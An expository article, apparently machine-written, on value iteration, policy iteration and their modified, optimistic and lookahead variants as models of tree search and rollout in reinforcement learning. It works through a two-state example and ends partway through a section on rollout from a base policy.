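# Modified and approximate policy iteration as models of tree search, rollout and lookahead in reinforcement learning

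## Markov decision processes, value iteration and policy iteration

Reinforcement learning studies how programs can learn from rewards which actions to take. Some of the strongest reinforcement learning programs also search, working out where their possible actions would lead before they act. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, presented AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It chooses each move by a search, trains a neural network to predict the search's preferred moves and the results of the games, and then searches again with the trained network. DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program with the same kind of loop, got slightly better with every round. Training on its own output could instead have entrenched its mistakes, which raises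 the question of which theorem, if any, guarantees the improvement. The best candidate comes from dynamic programming, the mathematics of sequential decisions. Silver and Barreto (2022), in *Simulation-based Search*, class AlphaZero as an instance of generalized policy iteration, a family of methods that alternate between evaluating a policy, or way of choosing actions, and improving it. In the exact version, policy iteration, no round can make the policy worse, and the process ends at the best possible policy. Practical programs depart from the exact version. Modified policy iteration cuts the evaluation short, and approximate policy iteration allows for errors in both evaluation and improvement.

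### States, policies and values

A Markov decision process models a sequence of decisions. At each step the decision-maker, called the agent, is in a state s and picks an action a. It then receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The reward and the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones, which is the Markov property. The sets of states and actions are finite here. A discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k. Discounting keeps the total reward finite. If each reward is at most R in absolute value, the total is at most R/(1 − γ) in absolute value, which is 10R at γ = 0.9 and 100R at γ = 0.99.

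The model is known if the algorithm has the transition probabilities and rewards, or an exact simulator of them. Board games are a good example because the rules determine which position follows a move.

A policy π assigns an action to every state. Its value v_π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards starting from state s and following π. The optimal value v*(s) is the highest value any policy achieves from s, and an optimal policy achieves it in every state.

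A very small problem is enough to see most of what follows. It has two states: s1 pays a reward of 0 per step and s2 pays 1, whichever action the agent takes. The action "stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "change" moves it to the other state. With γ = 0.9 the four possible policies have these values:

| Action in s1 | Action in s2 | Value of s1 | Value of s2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| stay | change | 0 | 1 |
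| stay | stay | 0 | 10 |
| change | change | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| change | stay | 9 | 10 |

The last policy is optimal. From s2, its discounted return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From s1, it collects the same rewards one step later, so its return is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

### The two Bellman operators

Let v be any list of numbers, one per state, that serves as a guess at what the states are worth. The Bellman operator of a policy, T_π, replaces the guess with the reward of one real step under π plus the discounted guess for the state that comes next:

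(T_π v)(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) v(s′), with the sum running over all s′.

The Bellman optimality operator, T, does the same with the best action in each state:

(T v)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ].

A policy π is greedy with respect to v if it picks a maximising action in every state, that is, if T_π v = T v. The value of π satisfies v_π = T_π v_π, because the value of a state under π is the expected sum of the first reward and the discounted value of the next state.

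*Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (Nanda and Chen, 2026) identifies two properties of these operators as the basis of both value iteration and policy iteration. One is monotonicity, which means that if u ≤ v in every state, then T_π u ≤ T_π v and T u ≤ T v in every state. This holds because probabilities are never negative, so a higher future value cannot lower a present one.

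The other property is contraction. The distance between two value functions u and v is the sup norm ‖u − v‖, their largest absolute difference over all states. An update is a contraction with factor γ if it always shrinks this distance to at most γ times its previous value. T_π is a contraction because the rewards cancel in T_π u − T_π v, which leaves γ times an average of the differences u − v at each state, and the absolute value of an average cannot exceed the largest absolute difference.

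For T the maximum gets in the way, since u and v may favour different actions. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, removes it with a short trick. Fix a state s and let a be the best action there under u. The same action is available under v, though it may not be the best one, so (T v)(s) is at least what a yields under v. Subtracting,

(T u)(s) − (T v)(s) ≤ γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [u(s′) − v(s′)] ≤ γ ‖u − v‖.

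Swapping u and v bounds the difference in the other direction. In the two-state problem, the guesses (5, 0) and (0, 1) are 5 apart. T maps them to (4.5, 5.5) and (0.9, 1.9), which are 3.6 apart, within the contraction bound of 4.5.

### Value iteration

Richard Bellman's algorithm of 1957 does nothing but apply T:

1. Start from any v_0.
2. Set v_(k+1) = T v_k, and repeat until the values barely change.
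3. Return a policy that is greedy with respect to the last v_k.

*On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013) describes value iteration as solving the problem for a horizon of one step, then two steps, and so on. So v_k, the value function after k iterations, gives the value of the best k-step plan from each state, where v_0 gives the value of the states in which the plan ends. A tree search of depth k from a state computes the same value for that state.

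Convergence follows from the Banach fixed-point theorem. When T is a contraction, the changes between successive iterates shrink by at least a factor of γ, so their sum is finite and the sequence converges to some x with T x = x. This fixed point is unique because T would move any two distinct fixed points closer together, which contradicts their being fixed.

It remains to show that x is the optimal value. Since x = T x uses the best action in each state, x is at least the expected value of one step's reward plus γ times x at the next state under any policy, even one that randomises or remembers the past. Applying this inequality n times shows that x is at least the policy's expected reward over n steps plus a remainder of order γ^n, which vanishes as n grows. So no policy has a value greater than x. The policy π that is greedy with respect to x attains this value, because T_π x = T x =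 x makes x the value of π. Hence x = v*, and a single policy is optimal in every state.

The speed comes from the same inequality. Since v* = T v*,

‖v_k − v*‖ = ‖T v_(k−1) − T v*‖ ≤ γ ‖v_(k−1) − v*‖ ≤ … ≤ γ^k ‖v_0 − v*‖.

Starting from (0, 1) in the two-state problem, value iteration produces (0.9, 1.9), (1.71, 2.71) and (2.439, 3.439), and converges to (9, 10). The errors are 9, 8.1, 7.29 and 6.561, so the bound is exact here, and it takes 65 iterations to come within 0.01. The greedy policy is optimal from the start, because (0, 1) already ranks s2 above s1, and that ranking is all the agent needs to change in s1 and stay in s2. The 65 iterations make the values more accurate without changing the policy. Rawat finds a similar result in a two-state problem about replacing a worn machine, also at γ = 0.9, where the greedy policy is optimal from the second iteration on but the values take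 59 iterations to come within 0.01.

### Policy iteration

Ronald Howard's algorithm of 1960 keeps a policy at every stage and computes what it is worth before changing it:

1. Start from any policy π.
2. Evaluation: find v_π exactly, by solving v = T_π v. This is a system of linear equations with one equation per state.
3. Improvement: let π′ be greedy with respect to v_π, keeping the old action wherever it is among the best.
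4. If π′ = π, stop. Otherwise put π′ in place of π and return to step 2.

The greedy step looks only one move ahead and assumes that the old policy takes over afterwards. It isn't obvious that following the new policy forever is also an improvement, and this is what Howard's policy improvement theorem establishes. Because π′ is greedy and v_π is the exact value of π,

T_π′ v_π = T v_π ≥ T_π v_π = v_π.

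So one step of π′ followed by π is at least as good as π. Now apply T_π′ to both sides again and again. Monotonicity preserves the inequality each time, which gives a rising chain

v_π ≤ T_π′ v_π ≤ (T_π′)² v_π ≤ … ,

and the chain converges to v_π′, since T_π′ is a contraction with that fixed point. Therefore v_π′ ≥ v_π in every state. If the two are equal everywhere, then v_π = T v_π, so v_π = v* and π was already optimal. Otherwise at least one state gains. No policy can then come back, and as there are finitely many policies the algorithm must reach an optimal one and stop.

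We would like to apply this theorem to a program that learns from its own search, but it requires exact evaluation and greedy improvement in every state. The two-state problem shows what can happen when the evaluation is inexact. Suppose the agent already has the optimal policy but estimates its value as (9, 8.9) instead of (9, 10). The greedy policy for that estimate stays in s1 and changes in s2, which is the worst of the four policies. An error of 1.1 in the estimate for one state therefore lowers the policy's true value by 9 in both states.

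With exact evaluation, policy iteration also satisfies the γ^k bound. Scherrer (2013), in *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, and Nanda and Chen both derive it by combining improvement with contraction. Since v_π′ ≥ v_π,

v_π′ = T_π′ v_π′ ≥ T_π′ v_π = T v_π.

Subtracting T v_π ≤ v_π′ from v* = T v* gives 0 ≤ v* − v_π′ ≤ T v* − T v_π. Because T is a contraction, ‖v* − v_π′‖ ≤ γ ‖v* − v_π‖, so after k rounds the error is at most γ^k times the initial error. The inequality T v_π ≤ v_π′ also shows that one round of policy iteration produces values at least as high as one application of T. By induction, if both methods start from the value of the same policy, policy iteration's values are at least as high as value iteration's after every round. Littman and colleagues take this comparison from Martin Puterman's textbook.

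One step of policy iteration can get much closer to the optimum than one step of value iteration. In the two-state problem, the policy "stay in s1, change in s2" has value (0, 1). Given these values, staying in s1 yields 0 and changing yields 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In s2, staying yields 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and changing yields 1. The greedy policy therefore reverses both actions, and its exact value is (9, 10). This is optimal, so a second improvement changes nothing and the algorithm stops. One step of value iteration from (0, 1) reaches only (0.9, 1.9).

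Rawat explains the difference using Newton's method, which solves a curved equation by repeatedly solving a straight-line approximation to it. T is the maximum of the operators T_π, each of which is linear plus a constant. The greedy policy's operator equals T at the current v and lies at or below T everywhere else, like a tangent to a convex curve. Policy iteration moves directly to the fixed point of this tangent. At v = (0, 1), that fixed point solves v(s1) = 0.9 v(s2) and v(s2) = 1 + 0.9 v(s2), which gives (9, 10).

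### The number of iterations and the cost of each

Finite termination is a weak promise by itself. A problem with 100 states and two actions in each has about 10^30 policies. Scherrer proved that policy iteration stops after at most

(state–action pairs − states) × ⌈ log(1/(1 − γ)) / (1 − γ) ⌉

iterations, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 2,400 for the 100-state problem at γ = 0.9. The proof shows that bad actions drop out for good. Define the loss of an action as what the agent gives up by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards, and consider the action with the largest loss in the starting policy. Any later policy that still uses this action falls short of v* by at least that loss. But the shortfall starts at no more than 1/(1 − γ) times the loss and shrinks by γ every round, so at γ = 0.9 it is too small after 24 rounds for the action to appear again. The same argument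 then disposes of another action, and so on.

The bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and no better proof can entirely remove this dependence. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, constructed deterministic problems with at most two actions per state on which policy iteration needs a number of iterations exponential in the number of states. The sequence of policies follows a binary counter, and each policy improves on the last, as Howard's theorem requires. The construction needs a discount factor extremely close to 1, with 1 − γ no larger than 4^(−N) for N states. If the agent instead changes its action only in the one state with the largest gain, the number of iterations on deterministic problems stays polynomial whatever the discount.

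Typical behaviour is much better than this, and the work per iteration then matters as much as the number of iterations. Littman and colleagues note that the improvement step takes on the order of A·S² operations for S states and A actions. An iteration of value iteration is essentially that step alone, but policy iteration must also solve its linear system, which takes on the order of S³ operations. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the improvement step takes roughly 10 million operations and the linear system roughly 1 billion. The table combines these operation counts with Rawat's iteration figures, which for value iteration count the iterations needed to cut the error by a factor of 100.

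| γ | Value iteration: iterations | Value iteration: operations | Policy iteration: typical iterations | Policy iteration: operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 44 | 0.4 billion | 5–8 | 5–8 billion |
| 0.95 | 90 | 0.9 billion | 5–8 | 5–8 billion |
| 0.99 | 459 | 4.6 billion | 5–10 | 5–10 billion |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the comparison somewhat favors value iteration, which leaves an error while policy iteration gives the exact answer. Even so, policy iteration takes few rounds but requires less total computation here only when γ is close to 1. Almost all of its computation goes into exact evaluation, and that precision is mostly unnecessary because the improvement step only has to identify the best action. Modified policy iteration, which Puterman and Moon Chirl Shin introduced in 1978, therefore replaces solving the linear system with a limited number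 of applications of T_π.

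## Evaluating a policy only partly: modified and lambda policy iteration

In modified policy iteration, the number of applications of T_π is a whole number m, chosen in advance:

1. Start from any values v_0.
2. Improvement: let π be greedy with respect to v_k.
3. Partial evaluation: set v_(k+1) = (T_π)^m v_k, and return to step 2.

The method is also called optimistic policy iteration because it improves the policy before it has finished evaluating the current one. The values v_k need not be the exact value of any policy.

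With m = 1, the update is T_π v_k, which equals T v_k because π is greedy, so the method is value iteration. As m grows, (T_π)^m v_k approaches v_π, the exact value of π, so the method approaches policy iteration.

Writing out the m applications shows what happens in between:

((T_π)^m v)(s) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + … + γ^(m−1) r_(m−1) + γ^m v(s_m) ],

where E is the expectation over what happens when the agent follows π from s, r_t is the reward at step t and s_m is the state it reaches after m steps. This is a truncated rollout. The agent follows π for m steps, adds up the discounted rewards, and uses the old value function for everything after that. Scherrer, Gabillon and colleagues (2012), in *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration*, build learning algorithms directly on this formula: they simulate m steps from a sample of states and fit the new value function to the totals.

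In the two-state problem with γ = 0.9, suppose m = 3 and the starting values are (0, 1). The greedy policy moves from s1 to s2 and stays in s2. A three-step rollout from s2 gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 × 1 = 3.439, and one from s1 gives 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 × 1 = 2.439. Value iteration also reached (2.439, 3.439), but it took three greedy steps instead of one.

That saving matters because a greedy step takes more computation than an application of T_π, which uses only one action per state. In the earlier problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions, a greedy step takes roughly 10 million operations and an application of T_π roughly 1 million. The greedy step already produces T_π v_k, so a full round takes about 10 + (m − 1) million operations. The table shows the computation needed to cut the error by a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99 if the greedy policy is already optimal and stays so.

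| m | Rounds | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (value iteration) | 459 | 4.6 billion |
| 5 | 92 | 1.3 billion |
| 20 | 23 | 0.67 billion |
| 50 | 10 | 0.59 billion |
| 459 | 1 | 0.47 billion |

The assumption makes large m look better than it is, because while the policy is still changing, a long evaluation refines the value of a policy that the next greedy step will replace. There is no general rule for choosing m, so people usually find it by trial, and good values tend to be well above 1. Puterman and Shin's original paper, *Modified Policy Iteration Algorithms for Discounted Markov Decision Problems*, recommends the method for problems with many states, many actions or sparse transitions (few possible next states), which reduce the computation needed to apply T_π. It also relates the method to Newton's method, which goes directly to the fixed point of the tangent T_π, while modified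 policy iteration takes m steps towards it.

### Mixing rollout lengths

Bertsekas and Ioffe (1996), in *Temporal Differences-Based Policy Iteration and Applications in Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, introduced a variant without a fixed m. Their λ-policy iteration averages over all rollout lengths n = 1, 2, 3, …, with weights that fall geometrically:

v_(k+1) = (1 − λ) Σ λ^(n−1) (T_π)^n v_k, where 0 ≤ λ < 1.

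The weight on length n is the probability that a rollout lasts exactly n steps if it continues after each step with probability λ. The average length is 1/(1 − λ). Setting λ = 0 gives value iteration, and letting λ approach 1 gives policy iteration.

With λ = 2/3 the average rollout length is three, as in the example above, but one round from (0, 1) gives (2.25, 3.25) rather than (2.439, 3.439). The mixture does slightly worse because a rollout of length n leaves a fraction γ^n of the error. The average of γ^n over the mixture is 0.75, while γ³ is 0.729.

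So the reason to mix lengths isn't faster convergence with exact arithmetic. It has to do with simulation, and a second form of the same update, which Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2019) give in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, makes it visible:

new v(s) = v(s) + E[ Σ (γλ)^t (r_t + γ v(s_(t+1)) − v(s_t)) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The inner bracket is the temporal difference, the gap between a one-step estimate of a state's value and its current value. A single simulated trajectory supplies all the temporal differences, and so the estimates for every rollout length. Their weights shrink by a factor of γλ per step rather than γ. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the weight falls below 1% after 40 steps instead of 459, so random events late in a trajectory add much less noise. But the method relies more heavily on the old values, which may be wrong. Bertsekas and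 Ioffe had large problems in mind, where simulation and approximation are unavoidable, and used the method to train a Tetris program. *Lambda-Policy Iteration* (Bertsekas, 2011) reviews the resulting questions of bias and places the method between value iteration and policy iteration, close to the version with fixed m.

### Convergence from any start

With exact arithmetic, modified policy iteration converges to v* from any starting values. The proof is easiest when the start satisfies T v_0 ≥ v_0 in every state, meaning that one step of the best action followed by v_0 is worth at least v_0 itself. Let π be greedy with respect to v_0. Then T_π v_0 = T v_0 ≥ v_0, and applying T_π again and again gives the same kind of rising chain as in Howard's theorem:

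v_0 ≤ T v_0 ≤ (T_π)² v_0 ≤ … ≤ (T_π)^m v_0 = v_1 ≤ v_π ≤ v*.

Since v_1 lies between T v_0 and v*, it is at least as close to v* as the next iterate of value iteration would be. The error therefore shrinks by a factor of γ or better. The chain also puts v_1 below v_π, so the policy is at least as good as the computed values suggest, which is a useful thing to know about a policy nobody has evaluated exactly. And v_1 satisfies the condition in turn, because

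T v_1 ≥ T_π v_1 = (T_π)^(m+1) v_0 ≥ (T_π)^m v_0 = v_1.

So the argument repeats in every round, and after k rounds the error is at most γ^k times the initial error. Efroni and colleagues note that Puterman and Shin's convergence theorem already assumed this condition on the starting point.

Some starts satisfy it automatically. One is the exact value of any policy. Another is the lowest possible return, R_min/(1 − γ), in every state, where R_min is the smallest reward. For any other v_0, subtract the same constant from every state:

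c = (largest value of v_0 − T v_0 over all states) / (1 − γ).

Lowering v_0 by c lowers T v_0 by only γc, because the future is discounted. The difference T v_0 − v_0 therefore rises by (1 − γ)c, which is just enough.

Subtracting the constant changes none of the algorithm's decisions. It lowers the estimated value of every action by γc, so the greedy policy stays the same, provided the shifted and unshifted runs break ties alike. After one round, their values still differ by a constant, now γ^m c, so the next greedy policy is also the same. This continues in every later round, and after k rounds the difference is γ^(mk) c, which goes to zero as k grows. Since the shifted run converges to v*, so does the unshifted one. A program can therefore skip the subtraction, which is needed only in the proof.

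The condition guarantees steady progress. Without it, the error can grow at first, as it does from the estimate (9, 8.9) in the previous section, whose error of 1.1 was enough to make the worst policy greedy. With m = 3, one round gives (6.561, 7.561), and the error more than doubles, to 2.439. The new values rank s2 above s1 again, so the next greedy policy is optimal and the error falls to 1.778, 1.296 and 0.945 in the following rounds. The condition fails here because T v_0 = (8.1, 9.1) is below v_0 in s1. Subtracting the required constant, 0.9/0.1 = 9, from both values gives the start (0, −0.1), which moves to (0, 1) in one round. The error shrinks from 10.1 to 9, but this start is much farther from the optimal values than the original estimate.

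Once the values are close enough to v*, such reversals stop. Suppose every non-optimal action is worse than the best one by at least g when future values are given by v*. An error below g/(2γ) is too small to close that gap, so the greedy policy is optimal. In the two-state problem g is 0.9, so an error below 0.5 is enough. From then on, every round applies an optimal policy's operator m times, and the error shrinks by a factor of γ^m per round instead of γ.

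*Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson, 2026) proves that convergence also holds beyond finite problems, with unbounded costs and with errors in both steps, as long as the errors vanish over time. The paper measures distance in a weighted sup norm, which allows larger differences in states where the values can be large.

### No norm makes the update a contraction

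Unlike T, the update of modified policy iteration is not a contraction in any norm when m is above 1. Scherrer and colleagues proved this using the two-state problem as a counterexample.

Take the starts (e, 0) and (0, e) for a tiny positive number e. The first ranks s1 slightly above s2, so its greedy policy stays in s1 and changes in s2. The second ranks them the other way round, and its greedy policy is the optimal one. After one round with m = 3 the values are

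- from (e, 0): (0.729e, 1 + 0.729e),
- from (0, e): (1.71 + 0.729e, 2.71 + 0.729e).

The results differ by exactly 1.71 in both states, however small e is. For general m the difference is (γ − γ^m)/(1 − γ), which is 0 for m = 1, about 5.5 for m = 10, and approaches 9 as m grows. Changing the norm doesn't help, because in any norm the distance between the starts shrinks in proportion to e, while the distance between the results stays at the same positive number. The update is discontinuous because it jumps wherever a small change in v switches the greedy policy, and applying T_π repeatedly magnifies the difference.

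The algorithm can still converge without being a contraction, because convergence requires each run to approach v*, whereas contraction requires runs from any two starts to approach each other. For e close to zero, both starts are about 10 away from v* = (9, 10). After one round, the first run is 9 away and the second is 7.29 away. The runs have separated because the second moved towards v* faster. From the second round on, both use the optimal policy, and the gap between them shrinks from 1.71 to 1.25 and then 0.91.

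The distinction matters once there are errors, because a contraction would limit the effect of a small disturbance on everything that follows. Without one, a disturbance of size e can change the next values by 1.71. The other standard argument, that the values always rise, also fails. Scherrer and colleagues point out that the values fall if they start very high, so they needed a new line of proof for their error bounds. The convergence result also depends on the greedy step looking one move ahead. After a deeper lookahead, the same partial evaluation can fail to bring the values closer to v*, even from a start that satisfies the corresponding condition.

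### Worst-case complexity

Partial evaluation has a disadvantage in the worst case. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations it needs is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem, here the number of state–action pairs, whatever the rewards and probabilities are. It is weakly polynomial if the bound may also depend on the number of digits needed to write the rewards and probabilities. Yinyu Ye proved in *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* (2011) that Howard's policy iteration is strongly polynomial for a fixed discount factor. Scherrer's bound in the previous section is also strongly polynomial in this sense, since it depends on the numbers of states and actions and the discount factor but not on the rewards.

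Modified policy iteration has no such guarantee. *Modified policy iteration algorithms are not strongly polynomial for discounted dynamic programming* (Feinberg, Huang and Scherrer, 2014) proves this with a problem that has three states and only one real decision. In state 1, the agent can either take a reward R and move to state 2, where the reward is 0 forever, or take nothing and move to state 3, where the reward is 1 per step forever. Moving to state 3 is worth γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9. R is slightly less than that, so moving to state 3 is optimal.

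All values start at zero. After n applications of T_π in total, state 3 has the value 10 × (1 − 0.9^n), so waiting appears to be worth 9 × (1 − 0.9^n). The algorithm switches to waiting only when this reaches R. For R = 8.9 that takes 43 applications, or 15 rounds with m = 3. For R = 8.999999 it takes 152 applications, or 51 rounds. The number of rounds grows without bound as R approaches 9, although the problem still has three states and four actions. Policy iteration computes the value of state 3 as exactly 10 and switches in its first improvement step.

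Feinberg and colleagues show by the same example that a scheme is not strongly polynomial if each evaluation has a positive probability of stopping after finitely many steps. Such schemes include λ-policy iteration with any λ below 1 and value iteration, for which *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (2013) had already given a similar example.

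This is a weak reason to prefer exact evaluation in practice. Each additional 9 in R adds only about 22 applications, so the count grows in proportion to the number of digits, and value iteration is weakly polynomial at a fixed discount. More importantly, the mistake hardly matters in the slow cases. With R = 8.999999, an agent that takes the immediate reward loses one millionth. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) shows that value iteration becomes strongly polynomial if a nearly optimal policy is good enough.

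Policy iteration's own guarantee depends on a fixed discount, as Zhong and Ye's counter construction shows. Policy iteration can be slow even when the rewards don't have many digits. In one version of the construction, the rewards are all whole numbers from 0 to 88, and the number of iterations still grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states.

### Learning from sampled returns

All of this assumes that the algorithm can apply T_π exactly, in every state. A program that learns from simulated games has only samples of what a policy earns, and it usually changes the policy long before those samples have averaged out. Tsitsiklis (2002), in *On the Convergence of Optimistic Policy Iteration*, analysed an extreme case, in which the policy changes after a single full rollout from each state. Round t has the following steps:

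1. Let π be greedy with respect to v_t.
2. From every state s, simulate one complete trajectory under π and record its discounted return G(s).
3. Set v_(t+1)(s) = (1 − β_t) v_t(s) + β_t G(s), where β_t is a step size between 0 and 1.

If β_t = 1/(t + 1), then v_t(s) is the plain average of all returns seen from s so far. Most of these returns came from policies that the algorithm no longer uses, so it isn't clear that the average should approach the value of any particular policy. Tsitsiklis proved that v_t converges to v* with probability 1 if the step sizes sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. A version that stores a value for each state–action pair also converges, which settled a question that Richard Sutton had listed as open in 1999. A version with λ-weighted returns converges too.

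The proof brings back the condition T v ≥ v. Ignore the noise for a moment, so that each return equals v_π(s). The new values are then a blend of v_t and v_π. Applying T_π to the blend gives the same blend of T_π v_t = T v_t and T_π v_π = v_π. Since T v_(t+1) is at least T_π v_(t+1), subtracting the new values leaves

T v_(t+1) − v_(t+1) ≥ (1 − β_t)(T v_t − v_t).

Any violation of the condition therefore fades away, and the step-size conditions ensure that the noise averages out. Wherever it starts, the algorithm moves into the region where progress is steady.

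The step that applies T_π to a blend works only if every state uses the same blending proportion, because T_π combines the values of different states. This condition holds if the algorithm updates all states in each round or picks one starting state uniformly at random, but it fails if some states come up more often than others. Tsitsiklis repaired that case by giving each state its own step size, one over the number of its updates so far. A known counterexample shows that the method may not converge if the order of updates is completely arbitrary, even if every state comes up infinitely often. Tsitsiklis called the results "quite fragile". The original proofs had two gaps, which Tsitsiklis (2020) closed in *Errata On the Convergence of Optimistic Policy Iteration* without changing the theorems.

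When the algorithm stores a value for each state–action pair, uniform updates would require starting equally often from every pair, which is infeasible in a large problem. Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026), in *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration*, proved that it is enough for updates to be uniform over the actions within each state. Some states may come up much more often than others, as long as none becomes vanishingly rare. They give the example of chess, which has on the order of 10^45 positions but only tens of legal moves in each, so it is easy to choose a random first move but not a random position.

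Their proof tracks changes in the policy instead of the values. Suppose that actions a and b have estimated values of 5 and 4, and that their true values under the current policy are 10 and 8. If both estimates move towards their true values at the same rate, b never overtakes a, because both its estimate and its true value are lower. An action can overtake another only if it is better under the current policy, so each change of policy is an improvement in Howard's sense. With unequal rates, a worse action can overtake a better one. If a moves a tenth of the way and b moves half, the estimates become 5.5 and 6, and the algorithm switches to b. In their experiments, strongly uneven updates could make the method settle on a suboptimal solution.

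Noise can still cause a bad switch. Oliviers and Vinnicombe show that, late enough in the run, each change of policy has at least some fixed probability of being an improvement. Because there are finitely many policies, a long enough sequence of consecutive improvements eventually occurs and ends at an optimal policy, where the algorithm then has a fixed chance of staying permanently. Since it has unlimited attempts, it eventually settles on an optimal policy with probability 1.

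The theorem covers only updates to the first state and action of each trajectory. This restriction discards a lot of data but does not always slow learning. In a small example at γ = 0.5, updating every pair on its first visit took about as many updates to settle on the optimal policy as updating only the first pair (roughly 70) from one start, and more from another. But a program that learns from complete games would normally use every position in each game. How often it updates an action then depends on the policy it is following, so the rates are no longer equal. Convergence proofs for Monte Carlo updates without uniform rates exist only in special cases, such as a discount below 1/2 or a feedforward structure, in which the agent never returns to an earlier state.

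## Lookahead and rollout as policy improvement

Modified policy iteration saves work in the evaluation step and leaves the improvement step as it was, so the greedy policy still looks a single move ahead. Game programs put most of their effort into the other step and look many moves ahead before choosing one. Their searches can combine three ingredients, which are easy to confuse:

- **Lookahead.** The search considers every action at each step and keeps the best. Each step of lookahead applies T.
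- **Rollout.** The agent follows a fixed policy μ, the base policy, so there is nothing left to choose. Each step of rollout applies T_μ.
- **Leaf values.** Where the search stops, an estimate v stands in for everything that would happen afterwards.

Bertsekas (2022), in *Newton's method for reinforcement learning and model predictive control*, combines all three in one formula. If the search looks h steps ahead, then follows μ for m steps and then uses v, its first action is greedy with respect to T^(h−1) (T_μ)^m v. Well-known programs differ in which parts they use:

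| Program | Lookahead | Rollout | Leaf values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD-Gammon, early versions | one or two steps | none | value network |
| TD-Gammon, 1996 version | short | truncated | value network |
| AlphaGo | long | to the end of the game | value network, averaged with the rollout result |
| AlphaZero | long | none | value network |

### What depth buys and what it costs

An h-greedy policy picks in each state the first action of an optimal h-step plan whose end states are worth v. Suppose the first action leads to s′. The best remaining h − 1 steps are then worth (T^(h−1) v)(s′), as in value iteration. So the first action maximises

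r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) (T^(h−1) v)(s′).

A policy π is h-greedy with respect to v if it is one-step greedy with respect to T^(h−1) v, that is, if T_π T^(h−1) v = T^h v. This form lets many results about one-step greedy policies carry over to h-greedy policies. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) base their proofs on it in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*.

The agent takes only the first action of the plan, then plans again from the next state. The value of the plan, T^h v, can therefore differ from the value of the policy.

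In the two-state problem with γ = 0.9, suppose v = (12, 0), which overrates s1. With one-step lookahead, staying in s1 looks worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 and changing looks worth 0. In s2, changing looks worth 1 + 10.8 = 11.8 and staying looks worth 1. The greedy policy therefore stays in s1 and changes in s2, and its true value is (0, 1), the worst possible. Two-step lookahead acts greedily on T v = (10.8, 11.8). Since s2 now has a higher value than s1, the agent changes in s1 and stays in s2, which is optimal.

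This example is kind to lookahead. The agent can reach either state from both s1 and s2, so T v always puts s2 exactly 1 above s1, whatever v was. Two-step lookahead can't go wrong here. For a guarantee that covers every problem, write u = T^(h−1) v and let π be greedy with respect to u. Then T_π u = T u, so

v* − v_π = (T v* − T u) + (T_π u − T_π v_π).

By contraction, the first bracket is at most γ‖v* − u‖ and the second at most γ‖u − v_π‖, which is in turn at most γ‖u − v*‖ + γ‖v* − v_π‖. Collecting terms gives (1 − γ)‖v* − v_π‖ ≤ 2γ‖u − v*‖. And since u comes from h − 1 applications of T, its error is at most γ^(h−1) times that of v. So

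‖v* − v_π‖ ≤ 2γ^h ‖v − v*‖ / (1 − γ).

However, deeper search takes more computation, because a full tree of depth h has b^h leaves if each step has b possible continuations. The table uses b = 30, roughly the number of legal moves in a chess position, and shows the factor by which the bound multiplies the error of v.

| Depth h | Factor at γ = 0.9 | Factor at γ = 0.99 | Leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
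| 1 | 18 | 198 | 30 |
| 2 | 16.2 | 196 | 900 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 190 | 24 million |
| 10 | 7.0 | 181 | 6 × 10^14 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 164 | 3 × 10^29 |

Halving the factor takes seven more steps at γ = 0.9, which multiplies the number of leaves by about 22 billion. At γ = 0.99 it takes 69 more steps. Deep search can still be worthwhile because the bound covers the worst case and is often very loose. For v = (12, 0), whose error is 10, the bound on the two-step policy's loss is 162, but the actual loss is zero.

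The count b^h also includes each path separately. When many paths lead to the same states, a program can compute T^(h−1) v for all states with h − 1 sweeps of value iteration. Tree search is for problems with too many states for even one sweep.

Deeper lookahead always lowers the bound on the loss, but not always the loss itself. Suppose that in state A the agent can stay, for a reward of 1 per step, or leave for state B with no reward. B leads to C, where the agent remains forever, and neither state gives any reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true values of A, B and C are 10, 0 and 0. Suppose also that the value estimate v is exact for A and B but is 20 for C. With one-step lookahead from A, the agent compares 10 for staying with 0 for leaving, and stays. With two-step lookahead, it reaches C, values leaving at 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, and leaves, so it receives no reward. With three-step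 lookahead, it stays, because its best plan is to collect one more reward and then leave. It makes the same plan again at every step, so it never leaves.

### Rollout from a base policy

Rollout gives a guarantee that lookahead from an arbitrary v does not. From the current state, the program tries each action once, follows the base policy μ from then on, and averages the discounted returns over many simulations. With enough simulations, the average for action a approaches

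r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v_μ(s′).

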